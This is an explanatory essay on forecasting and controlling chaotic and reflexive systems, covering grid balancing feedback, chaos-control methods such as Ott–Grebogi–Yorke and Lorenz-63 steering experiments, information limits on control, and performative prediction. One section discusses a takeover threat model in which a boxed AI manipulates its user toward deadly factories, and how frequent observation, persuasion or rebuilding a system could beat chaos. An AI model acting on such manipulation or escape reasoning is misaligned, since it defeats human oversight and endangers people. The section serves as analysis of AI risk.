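# Can AI systems safely intervene in the chaotic and reflexive systems they forecast?

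## Forecasting a system and acting on it

A forecast becomes part of the system it describes as soon as someone acts on it. The Dutch electricity grid is an example. Every minute, the national grid operator, TenneT, reports on its *balance delta* web page how much power it is adding or removing to keep supply equal to demand. Owners of batteries, solar parks and other fast equipment react to this figure, which is a few minutes old, because they earn money by covering a shortage or absorbing a surplus. If too many react to a shortage at once, they turn it into a surplus, and the figure they reacted to no longer describes the grid. In March 2025 the Dutch grid operators asked their regulator for a rule change to address these swings. According to their request, Netbeheer Nederland's *codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, the swings are large enough to affect the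 frequency of the European grid.

The published figure may have been accurate for the minute it described, but the problem arose in the response to it. The same thing can happen when an AI system forecasts prices, infections or storms and then acts on its forecasts. Two properties of the system it acts on make the result hard to foresee.

### Chaotic and reflexive systems

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until long-range forecasts fail. Two pinballs launched from almost the same point move further apart with every bumper they strike, until they are in different parts of the table, although nothing random has happened to either. Exponential growth also limits how much better measurement can help. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in the first measurement then extends the useful forecast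 by two days, and a measurement a thousand times as precise extends it by only about twenty. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart, and so measures how quickly forecasts lose accuracy.

In a reflexive system, participants respond to forecasts about the system, and their response changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app at the end of a big concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, and the app finds that a small country road is faster. Although no driver is trying to fool the app, so many follow its advice that the country road jams.

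A system can be chaotic, reflexive, both or neither. Tides are neither, because tide tables are accurate far in advance and reading them doesn't change the tides. The pinball table is chaotic but not reflexive. The road after the concert is reflexive, whether or not its traffic is also chaotic. The atmosphere is chaotic, and it would also become reflexive if someone used forecasts to decide where to intervene in it.

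Chaos and reflexivity call for largely different remedies, so it matters which one is causing the trouble. More precise instruments extend a weather forecast. They would do very little for the navigation app, which already has data on how fast traffic is moving but not on how many drivers will follow its suggestion.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. Morgenstern distinguished social events, which can react to a forecast, from natural events, which cannot. Batteries make that distinction doubtful, since the participants that react to the Dutch signal are largely machines. A better test is whether anything in the system uses the forecast as an input.

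Reflexivity is a matter of degree. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets (where people bet on events and the price serves as a public probability), cites evidence that public forecasts have mixed effects on behaviour and that people often overstate those effects. According to the paper, the response is likely to be strongest when the signal is public, easy to read and credible to outsiders, the change in it lasts, and the people concerned are trying to coordinate under uncertainty.

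### The loop from forecast to action

An intervention is an action that someone takes to change a system's course, as opposed to observing or predicting it. Several steps lie between a forecast and its consequences. For the software that runs a grid battery, they look roughly like this:

1. Observe: the software reads the latest published imbalance, which is already a few minutes old.
2. Forecast: it estimates the imbalance and the price over the next few minutes.
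3. Decide: it chooses whether to charge or discharge, and by how much. The owner wants profit and the grid operator wants balance, and these usually point the same way, though not always.
4. Act: the battery changes its output almost at once.
5. Observe again: the new reading combines the original disturbance, the battery's own effect and the effect of every other battery whose software read the same page.

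Observing the system again after acting on it makes this a closed loop, in which each action depends on the results of earlier ones. A thermostat runs a closed loop, but a timer that switches on the heating at six every morning does not, because it never checks the temperature.

A closed loop lets a controller correct its own mistakes, but the controller can also overcorrect. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (2026), a study of the Belgian grid, reports that oscillations start when the combined reaction exceeds the volume needed to restore balance. As a hypothetical example, suppose the grid is 300 megawatts short, and the batteries together respond with 1.5 times whatever imbalance they see, keeping each adjustment in place. They add 450 megawatts, which leaves a surplus of 150. They then take away 225, which leaves a shortage of 75, and the swings die out. If they respond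 with 2.5 times the imbalance instead, the same shortage becomes a surplus of 450, then a shortage of 675, and the swings keep growing until something stops them. This can happen even if no single owner is reckless, because the multiplier depends on the batteries' combined response.

*Behind the price* (2017) describes a similar loop for traders, based on the investor George Soros's account. A participant perceives a situation, interprets it, chooses a strategy and acts. The action changes the situation, so it may no longer have the effect the participant intended. Soros added that people's views are biased or inconsistent at every stage. Traders therefore act on their misreadings of the market, and their trades change the market that others are trying to read.

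When the forecaster is a machine-learning model, a slower loop runs alongside the fast one. Developers train the model on past data and deploy it, people adapt, the data change, and developers retrain it. Researchers call it performative prediction when deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it has to predict. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that retraining soon leads back to the same problem, and that a model that no longer fits the data stays in use in the meantime.

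### Three questions that sound alike

People often ask for "a forecast" without saying which of these they want answered:

- What will happen?
- What will happen if someone publishes the forecast?
- What will happen if someone takes a given action?

In the concert example, again with invented numbers, the country road would take 20 minutes if nobody recommended it. That forecast stays correct only as long as the app keeps it private. If the app shows 20 minutes to several thousand drivers, the road may take 45. Publishing a different figure could produce a different result. If the police close the road to everyone but residents, or the app sends only every third car that way, the journey time will be different again, and neither 20 nor 45 helps anyone to work it out.

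In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot change events, from public ones, which may. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner build on this distinction. Grid researchers have begun to account for the effects of publishing their forecasts. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using MCTS* (2024) describes a search method that tests candidate prices on a simulated grid, where trained software agents run virtual batteries and respond to each price. Compared with Belgium's existing way of publishing prices, the method improved accuracy by 20.4% under ideal conditions and by 12.8% under more realistic ones. This is evidence that a forecaster can account for responses to its forecasts, at least when it models the responders well.

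Confusing a forecast with the effect of an action is probably the more dangerous mistake. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. One estimates which patients will soon return after discharge. A high score prompts follow-up care, and if that care keeps the patient well, the prediction looks wrong. The other estimates which patients are likely to die. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look right. Ranking these models by how often their predictions came true could therefore favor the harmful one. The records show only what happened after the doctors acted, not what would have happened otherwise.

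Publishing a forecast can be an intervention if the publisher means to change the outcome. TenneT publishes its figure so that others will help balance the grid, whereas a weather service that publishes a rainfall forecast isn't trying to change how much it rains.

### Weather, epidemics, grids and markets

Weather is the clearest example of a chaotic system, and forecasts do not change it. A hurricane warning can lead people to evacuate a city, but it does not affect the storm's path. The warning does change how many people are hurt, so a forecast of casualties is reflexive even though a forecast of the path is not. The question of intervention arises only when someone tries to alter the weather itself by acting on the air or the clouds.

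In an epidemic, people who hear a forecast of rising infections may stay at home, and governments may close schools. Both responses reduce the infections that were forecast. The effect can take days or weeks to show up in case counts, so a forecaster may mistake the effect of last month's warning for a change in the disease.

Electricity grids respond through automatic devices and prices, within minutes or faster. Operators know that their own data can trigger these responses. Austria's grid operator, APG, began voluntarily publishing near-real-time figures in 2021, and its notice, *Control Area Imbalance*, allows for the possibility that market participants' reactions will affect the security of the system. Automatic devices can also disturb a grid with no forecast involved. Researchers at Germany's Forschungszentrum Jülich traced a brief spike in demand that recurs every minute to many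 large batteries running routine power checks at the same moment, according to the centre's *Mystery of 60-Second Fluctuations in Power Grids Solved*.

Markets respond to forecasts through trading. If traders learn that a share will rise on Friday, they buy on Thursday, and the Friday rise disappears. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) treats this as the deepest difference between markets and weather. On its account, traders set prices by acting on their forecasts and remove any pattern they can exploit, which is part of why prices are hard to forecast.

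### Degrees of control authority

Control authority is the permission and the technical means to act on a system without a person approving each action. An AI system's role can be placed on a scale of four levels. At the first level, it gives advice and people decide what to do with it. At the second, it proposes a specific action and carries it out after a person approves. Under this definition, it has no control authority at either of these two levels. At the third, it acts by itself within limits that someone else has set on how much, how fast or how long it may act. At the fourth, it acts without such limits.

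Systems that only give advice, such as the hospital model that predicts deaths and the navigation app, can still do damage. Requiring human approval protects people only if the approver has time to think. A grid can swing from shortage to surplus in minutes, so a person who must confirm every battery's response may end up approving them all without considering each one.

*Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) describes a Belgian example of action within limits. The grid operator, Elia, lets power companies depart from their schedules to help the grid, but only if they have physical plant, and it can tell them to return to a balanced position. Elia excludes purely financial traders because several of them making the same mistake at once might leave an imbalance that nobody could correct in time.

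Limiting how each participant responds to a forecast may not limit their combined response. The Dutch operators proposed a cap on how fast each installation could change its output in response to the published signal. In a submission that Netbeheer Nederland attached to the request, two trade associations replied that as more solar, wind and storage came online, installations could together produce the same swings even if each one obeyed the cap.

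### What "safely" means

An AI system intervenes safely if outcomes are no worse than they would have been without it, its worst case is bounded, and people can detect its errors and safely stop it.

The system should be compared with what would realistically happen without it. Tolstrup and colleagues report that before Belgium changed its imbalance pricing in 2012, imbalances often lasted all day without power companies correcting them, and Elia very often had to ask neighbouring operators for help. A grid that sometimes overshoots should be compared with that record, since perfect balance was never a realistic alternative.

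An intervention that works well on average can still occasionally be disastrous, so the worst case needs its own bound. The Dutch operators refused to accept the swings as a normal feature of a flexible grid because in extreme cases they could cause an emergency. Capping a battery's output limits the harm that one battery can do to a grid. Such bounds are hard to set in a chaotic system because a small action can have large effects later, so capping the size of the action does not by itself cap the consequences.

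Detecting errors can be hard even with good meters. In January 2026 the Dutch operators withdrew their proposed cap. Their letter, Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026), mentions concerns about enforcement, since the regulator could not see how the operators would check which installations were responding to the signal. A plant may change its output quickly in response to the published figure or for some other reason, and the meter shows the same curve in both cases.

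Stopping also has drawbacks. The Dutch operators considered ending publication of the balance figure altogether but decided against it. TenneT would then have had to buy more balancing energy itself, using up flexible capacity that the grid also needs to secure supply and relieve congested lines. Anyone who wants to be able to switch off a system that other people depend on has to keep a replacement ready.

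## How small pushes can steer a chaotic system

How far ahead anyone can forecast a chaotic system depends on its Lyapunov exponent. If two states start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, the distance between them after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ is the exponent. (Strictly, λ is the long-run average of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) as the starting distance shrinks towards zero.) A system has as many exponents as it has variables. A positive exponent means that states spread apart in some direction, and a negative one means that they draw together. A chaotic system has at least one positive exponent, and the largest soon dominates the error in a forecast.

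Suppose a forecast starts with an error δ₀ and stays useful until the error reaches Δ. Setting δ(T) = Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

If errors double every two days, their growth rate λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecast whose initial error is 1% of the largest tolerable error then stays usable for ln(100)/0.35 days, or about 13. Measuring the initial state ten times as precisely extends the forecast by ln(10)/0.35 days, which is less than a week.

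λ is an average, and the actual rate of error growth varies considerably with the starting state. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) shows that in a simple chaotic model, a small error may not grow at all from one starting state but soon make the forecast useless from another. Weather centres estimate how predictable the current situation is by running an ensemble, typically about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and measuring how fast they diverge. A controller can use the same information to decide when to push.

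### When better measurement stops helping

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in flows like the atmosphere, where large and small motions affect each other, better instruments cannot extend forecasts indefinitely, even though the formula seems to allow it. Errors in the position of a large low-pressure system double every three days or so, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Because the growth rate rises as the error shrinks, no single λ covers every scale.

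Palmer illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose its observations are perfect and it forecasts low-pressure systems well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes confines the errors to smaller motions, but if those errors grow twice as fast, the gain is only three and a half days. The next halving gains half as much again. Even after infinitely many halvings the horizon is

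7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

In Lorenz's words, the horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". The 14-day figure is an illustration, and when Palmer wrote, nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow strictly have this property. But if Lorenz was right, no one can push the atmosphere once and know how that push will affect the weather a month later, however good their instruments.

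### Why sensitivity makes control cheap

In a chaotic system, the effect of a small push grows exponentially, just as forecast errors do. If errors grow at a rate λ, a push of size u made a time T in advance shifts the system by about u e^(λT), so a controller that wants a shift of Δ needs a push of about Δ e^(−λT). With errors that double every two days, a push made 13 days ahead can be about 1% of the shift it is meant to produce. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000) point out in their review *The control of chaos* that in a system that isn't chaotic, pushes generally have to be about as large as the motion they are meant to change.

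But the controller's error about the current state grows by the same factor as the push. If the push is smaller than that error, the error will have a visible effect by the time the push does, so the controller can't tell where the system would have gone without the push. A single tiny push far in advance will almost certainly change the outcome, but nobody can predict how.

Methods for controlling chaos work by making many small pushes and observing the system between them, so each push has to be right only for a short time. In *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) reported the first experiment that used chaotic sensitivity to small changes to bring a physical system quickly from an arbitrary state to a chosen one.

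### The Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method

The best-known method comes from Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*. It relies on a fact about the attractor, the set of states that a system settles into and keeps revisiting. A chaotic attractor contains infinitely many periodic orbits, paths that would repeat for ever if the system followed them exactly. All of them are unstable, so the system follows one for a while, drifts off and later picks up another. The method holds the system on one of these existing orbits:

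1. Record the system for long enough to find some of its short periodic orbits. This takes only measurements, so the experimenter need not know the equations.
2. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance.
3. Measure how quickly the system leaves that orbit, and how far the orbit moves when someone slightly changes an adjustable setting, such as a voltage.
4. Wait. The system visits every part of its attractor sooner or later, so it will pass close to the chosen orbit.
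5. When it does, change the setting just enough for the next state to land on a path that leads back to the orbit.
6. Measure again on the next pass and repeat. If the required change exceeds a preset maximum, make no change and go back to waiting.

Boccaletti and colleagues work through the method on the logistic map, a one-line rule that produces chaos: the next value of x is r·x·(1 − x), where r is the adjustable setting. At r = 3.8 the rule is chaotic, but x = 0.7368 is a fixed point, a value that would repeat for ever if x hit it exactly. Near that point their formula works out as

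change in r ≈ 9.3 × (x − 0.7368).

Suppose x is 0.002 above the fixed point. Without a correction, it would miss the fixed point by 0.0036 on the next step and by more on the step after that. Raising r by about 0.019, or half a percent, cuts the next miss to about 0.00003.

The smaller the allowed pushes, the longer the controller must wait for the system to come close enough to the desired orbit. In a one-variable system like this, halving the largest allowed push doubles the average wait, and with more variables the wait grows faster than that. Targeting methods, which also push the system while it is still far from the orbit, can shorten the wait by orders of magnitude. Noise can also disrupt control. Ott and colleagues tested their method on the Hénon map, a two-variable rule, and let the controller change a setting of 1.29 by up to 0.2, or about 15%. Even with pushes that large, random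 disturbances occasionally knocked the system off its orbit, and it wandered chaotically until it came close enough for the controller to catch it again. Such excursions may be acceptable in a laser but much less so in a power grid, where even a short one can be what the operator wants to prevent.

The pushes that steer a chaotic system can sometimes be smaller than the disturbances acting on it. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) describes a method for keeping a system out of an unwanted state without holding it to one orbit. In one of the paper's examples, pushes of at most 0.055 were enough to do this despite disturbances of up to 0.080.

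Boccaletti and colleagues reported that, by 2000, experimenters had controlled chaos in a vibrating metal ribbon, electronic circuits, lasers, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart. They considered it an open question whether anyone could also control patterns spread out in space, such as turbulent flow.

### Steering a simulated "nature"

The atmosphere is spread out in space, and nobody can wait for it to drift close to a convenient orbit. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, based a different approach on the tools of weather forecasting. In a control simulation experiment, one computer run stands in for nature. The controller receives only noisy observations of this run, not its true state, and has to steer it with small pushes.

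The experiment used Lorenz-63, a system of three equations that Lorenz published in 1963, as its "nature". The system's state circles in one of two regions, which look like the wings of a butterfly, and switches between them at irregular intervals. The aim was to keep it in one wing. Every eight time steps, the controller combined new observations with three parallel forecasts to estimate the current state. It then ran the three forecasts forward, for about 300 steps (four laps of a wing) in the most successful set-up. If at least one forecast switched wings, the controller took one that switched and one that stayed, used the difference between them as the direction of the push, and pushed at each of the next seven steps. Otherwise it did nothing. Pushing in randomly chosen directions didn't work.

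Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs of 8,000 steps for each setting. With four-lap forecasts and all three variables observed and pushed, the results were:

| Size of each push | Runs that stayed in one wing (of 40) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

Pushing harder made control worse, partly because of false alarms. Sometimes a forecast switched wings when "nature" would not have done so, and the controller pushed unnecessarily. These pushes did no harm when they were small, but those above 0.2 could themselves spoil the control. Control also rarely worked when the forecasts covered less than about two and a half laps.

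Miyoshi and Sun stress that pushes of about 0.04 can be enough, which is only 3% of the typical observation error and an eighth of the error in the estimated state. Those percentages describe a single push, but the controller makes seven in a row. At 0.05 each, they can add up to 0.35 per cycle, slightly more than the typical error of 0.32 in the estimated state. Each push was also about 9% of the distance the system moved in one step, which is small but considerably larger than the tiny disturbances usually associated with the butterfly effect.

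*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (Sawada, 2024) presents a more efficient way to choose the pushes. Forecasters already use the ensemble Kalman filter to correct an ensemble of forecasts with new observations, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Sawada's method, Ensemble Kalman Control, uses the filter twice. The controller first uses it as usual to estimate the current state, then runs the ensemble forward. It then gives the filter an invented observation that the system is in the desired wing at the end of the forecast. The filter calculates how the current state would have to differ for the system to end up there, and this difference is the push.

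With suitable settings, the method kept Lorenz-63 in one wing for all 16,000 observation cycles. When Sawada ran Miyoshi and Sun's method for comparison, with pushes of 0.05, it sometimes failed. The new method also needed smaller pushes when both used 300-step forecasts. It worked with much shorter forecasts too, but the pushes then had to be larger because they had less time to grow. Long forecasts combined with a strong emphasis on reaching the goal sometimes made the calculation unstable when the system was in the wrong wing, and with one setting the system left its attractor. An operator of a real system would have to rule that out, because the system never reaches states outside its attractor by itself and nobody has data on them.

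### The price of control in information

A controller can make its pushes tiny, but it can't do without information. Think of its uncertainty as a small region containing all the states the system might be in. Instability stretches that region by a factor of e^(λt). To shrink it back to its old size, new data must show which of e^(λt) equal pieces holds the true state, and that takes λt/ln 2 bits. Adding up all the unstable directions gives the data-rate theorem: to keep track of a system, and so to hold it in place, a controller must receive more bits per unit of time than the unstable directions generate,

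R > (sum of the positive λ) / ln 2.

This form is exact for linear systems. For nonlinear ones, mathematicians replace the sum with an entropy, a measure of how fast the system produces distinguishable histories. *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents* (2016) reviews such results, including one in which the critical bit rate equals the system's topological entropy. *State Estimation of Continuous-time Dynamical Systems with Uncertain Inputs with Bounded Variation* (2020) proves that, for a broad class of systems, no estimation algorithm with a fixed bit rate can work at a rate below the entropy. If one did, it would cover all the system's possible histories with fewer approximations than the minimum required.

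Controlling Lorenz-63 takes little information. Its one positive Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9 per time unit, or 1.3 bits per time unit. A lap of a wing takes about 0.75 time units, so the controller needs roughly one bit per lap, about enough to specify which wing comes next. Miyoshi and Sun's controller received observations every 0.08 time units, so each had to supply only about a tenth of a bit on average. The atmosphere has far more unstable directions, and if Lorenz was right about small eddies, the smallest ones generate information fastest.

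Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a related limit. They measure uncertainty about the system's state as entropy, in bits, and show that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is how much a controller that observes the system can reduce uncertainty about its state. The first term on the right is the largest reduction possible without observing, and I(X;C) is the information the controller has gathered about the state. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one extra bit of reduction. Imagine a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping an unknown switch leaves it just as unknown. If it looks first, which gives it one bit, it can always make sure the switch ends up off. In the logistic map, if each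 step doubles the range of possible states, the controller must locate the state to within half the range it is meant to maintain.

The inequality's term for blind control also matters, because someone who can redesign a system so that its own dynamics draw states together needs much less information than someone who can only nudge it. A funnel, for example, brings every marble to the same spot although nobody measures where the marbles start. The inequality is strongest for a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for many steps very weak, so it does not give a firm estimate of the information needed for a long series of interventions.

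### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

Some researchers have used chaos to argue that even a superintelligent AI would face hard limits. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, starts with a familiar kind of story. An AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its user's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. According to AI Impacts, no intelligence could plan this, because something chaotic along the chain would make the next link unpredictable. More generally, many skills depend on prediction, so chaos limits skill wherever it limits prediction. An AI can be much better than humans at chess, but not at planning a pinball shot that bounces more than a few times.

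Critics reply that this confuses predicting a system with controlling it. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim for a ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the bumpers, so they don't have to calculate long series of bounces. Fusion researchers use fast-responding magnets to confine turbulent plasma, even though they could not forecast its motion for long. On this view, speed, foresight and force can partly replace one another, so a controller that corrects often enough needs neither long forecasts nor strong pushes. An AI whose only goal was a high score could also open the machine and rebuild it, as with the funnel.

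AI Impacts concedes much of this. It accepts that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or avoiding the chaotic parts of the table, and that people could partly control the weather if they adjusted their inputs daily. It also doubts that people helped by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. The remaining dispute is mostly about how many of the things a powerful AI might want to do resemble the remark in the story rather than the ball on the flipper. The experiments on toy models suggest four conditions that distinguish the two cases.

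A controller needs to observe the system often. In Miyoshi and Sun's main experiments, errors grew by only about 7% on average between observations, which would take about five hours in a system whose errors double every two days. Control still worked when they observed the system a third as often, or measured only one suitable variable. The AI in the story can't observe the system a second time, so AI Impacts is right about that plan. Persuasion is harder to rule out, because a persuader in conversation hears a reply every few seconds and can adjust, which requires far less foresight than simulating the whole exchange. This weakens AI Impacts's argument that people are harder to manipulate than some fear, since chaos in the brain makes it impossible to simulate a person accurately for more than about a second.

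The push also has to arrive in time. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) deals with systems that change as fast as the controller can measure and respond, or faster. The method calculates each push one or more cycles ahead, which gives the controller more time but makes it less accurate. Near the fixed point of the logistic map, where errors grow by a factor of 1.8 per step, a controller that works two steps ahead faces more than three times the error. Fast machines have an advantage here, but only where their actuators are fast too. An AI that decides in a millisecond gains little if it has to wait a day for a cloud-seeding aircraft to carry out its instructions.

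A good model of the system's behaviour near its current state is just as necessary. The toy experiments met this requirement easily, because Miyoshi and Sun's controller, like Sawada's, forecast with exactly the equations that governed its "nature". Real weather can diverge from a forecast even between two observations, so Liu, Huang and Lall (2025), in *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, added noise and changing seasons to another three-variable model. In the public review of *Targeted Adaptive Chaos Control of Regimes and Eddy Strength* (2025), which covers related experiments, an author acknowledged that some starting states are too chaotic to control with small pushes. A referee added that pushing a variable in such a model may not correspond to anything that people could physically do to the air. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control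 simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small pushes to prevent extremes in a larger model that they observed only partially, and other researchers have worked on simulated cyclones. An AI forecaster may not provide the good local model that control requires, since some AI weather models don't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors.

Finally, all of these experiments had only one controller. Suppose a second controller wanted Lorenz-63 in the opposite wing and had the same observations and the same pushes. The system's sensitivity would help both equally, and either could undo the other's small push with one of its own if it acted before the effect of the first had grown. Whoever observed and acted faster, or could push harder, would have the advantage. People who notice what an AI is doing can act as the second controller, but only if they notice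 early. Controllers can also interfere with each other unintentionally, as the Dutch batteries do.

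## How a forecast changes the outcome it predicts

Lorenz-63 follows the same course whether or not anyone forecasts it, unless a controller pushes it. A reflexive system can change course as soon as someone publishes a forecast, so it isn't obvious that a published forecast can ever be correct. Social scientists debated this question long before machine learning.

### Can a public forecast come true?

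Morgenstern expected public economic forecasts to be self-defeating. Like the navigation app's forecast for the country road, they would prove wrong because people acted on them. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling, a term the sociologist Robert Merton introduced in a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. If enough depositors believe a rumour that a healthy bank is about to fail, their withdrawals cause it to fail.

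In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that a forecaster can allow for the response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the argument. Let p be the share of the vote that a pollster forecasts for a candidate, and R(p) the share the candidate wins once voters have seen the forecast. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. As a hypothetical example, suppose some voters move towards whichever candidate is behind, so that

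R(p) = 0.6 − 0.2 × (p − 0.5).

Publishing 60% then produces a result of 58%, and publishing 58% produces 58.4%. But publishing 58.33% produces 58.33%.

At least one forecast is correct whenever the result responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a very small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result must lie between 0% and 100%, so the result minus the forecast is at least zero when the pollster forecasts 0% and at most zero when the pollster forecasts 100%. Because this difference changes continuously, it must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct.

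The argument fails without continuity. Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast chance of graduating is 50% or less, and that one group of pupils graduates 70% of the time with help and 40% without it. If the school's model forecasts 50% or less for them, they get help and 70% graduate. If it forecasts above 50%, they get no help and 40% graduate, so no single forecast is correct. Cutoffs like this are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help.

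Even when a correct forecast exists, the 1954 argument doesn't give a practical way to find it. The obvious method is to publish a forecast, see what happens and try again.

### Refitting a forecast to its own effects

Suppose the outcome averages 10 + bθ when the forecast is θ. The feedback gain b is how much the average outcome changes when the forecast increases by one unit. Forecasts are self-defeating if b is negative and self-fulfilling if it is positive. A correct forecast satisfies θ = 10 + bθ, so it equals 10/(1 − b). After each round, the forecaster uses the average outcome as the next forecast.

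| Feedback gain b | Correct forecast | Forecasts, starting from 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.67 | 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.88, 6.56 | settles |
| −1.5 | 4 | 5, 2.5, 6.25, 0.63, 9.06 | swings ever more widely |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5, 12.5, 16.25, 18.13, 19.06 | settles |
| 1.5 | −20 | 5, 17.5, 36.25, 64.38, 106.56 | runs away |

With a gain of −0.5, the error changes sign and halves in each round. With a gain of −1.5, a forecast of 4 would still be correct, because publishing it would lead to an average outcome of 4. But any error changes sign and grows by half in each round, so a forecast that starts 1 too high is about 5 too high four rounds later. In the hypothetical battery example described earlier, the weaker response likewise multiplies the imbalance by −0.5 each time, and the stronger one multiplies it by −1.5.

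A forecaster can also use the same data to calculate the gain, b. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a general version of this example and shows that two rounds of refitting are enough. In the second row of the table, lowering the forecast from 5 to 2.5 raised the outcome from 2.5 to 6.25. The outcome moved 1.5 times as far as the forecast, in the opposite direction, so b is −1.5 and the forecaster can go straight to the correct forecast, 4. This shortcut works only if the response is linear and stays the same from round to round. Hardt also shows that penalising large forecasts can make refitting converge, although generally to an incorrect value.

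### The performative prediction framework

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended this reasoning from single forecasts to machine-learning models. Their θ stands for all of a model's adjustable numbers. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data people generate after the model θ is deployed. In the running example, D(θ) is the spread of outcomes around 10 + bθ. For a bank's lending model, D(θ) would cover both applications and repayments, because applicants may change their finances to qualify and a high interest rate makes default more likely.

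A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one piece of data z. A common choice is the squared error. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining it on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model, when each model is instead judged on the data that its own deployment would produce.

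Developers can check stability by retraining the model and seeing whether it changes. They have no such check for optimality, because data from one deployment don't show how people would have responded to another.

In the running example, the stable forecast is also the optimal one, provided that the forecast shifts the outcomes without changing their spread. The two differ in a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues. If the coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the stable forecast is 75%. This matches the coin's actual chance of heads and has an average squared error of 0.188. The optimal forecast is 83%, although heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the error to 0.183.

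### When retraining converges

Whether repeated retraining settles down depends on three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. To measure the distance between two distributions, imagine each as a heap of earth and find the least average distance that someone would have to carry the earth to turn one heap into the other.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, is the least rate at which its slope rises as the model changes. If γ is large, the loss has a sharp minimum, and a small change in the data hardly moves the best model.
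- β, the smoothness of the loss, limits how much its slope can change when the data move by one unit.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a stable model, and there is only one. After k rounds, the remaining distance from it is at most

(εβ/γ)^k × the initial distance.

The proof compares two models that are a distance d apart. Deploying one instead of the other shifts the data by at most εd. This shift changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. The best-fitting model is where the slope is zero. Because the slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, the best-fitting model moves by at most βεd/γ. If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining brings any two models closer, so repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

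In the running example with squared error, the slope of the loss is 2(θ − z). It changes by 2 when either θ or z changes by one unit, so γ and β are both 2 and their ratio is 1. The sensitivity is the size of b, so the theorem guarantees convergence when b lies between −1 and 1, as in the table.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining may never settle if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped. For example, if the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, the best model is always at one end of the permitted range. The response to the model, however weak, can tilt the line the other way and send the next model to the opposite end.

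Beyond the threshold, a stable model may exist but be very hard to find. With a single number to forecast, finding it took two rounds and some arithmetic. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that with many parameters, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is slightly more than 1. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would change alone, in a general game, and there is probably no efficient method for that. The result concerns the worst case, so a stable model may still be easy to find in particular systems.

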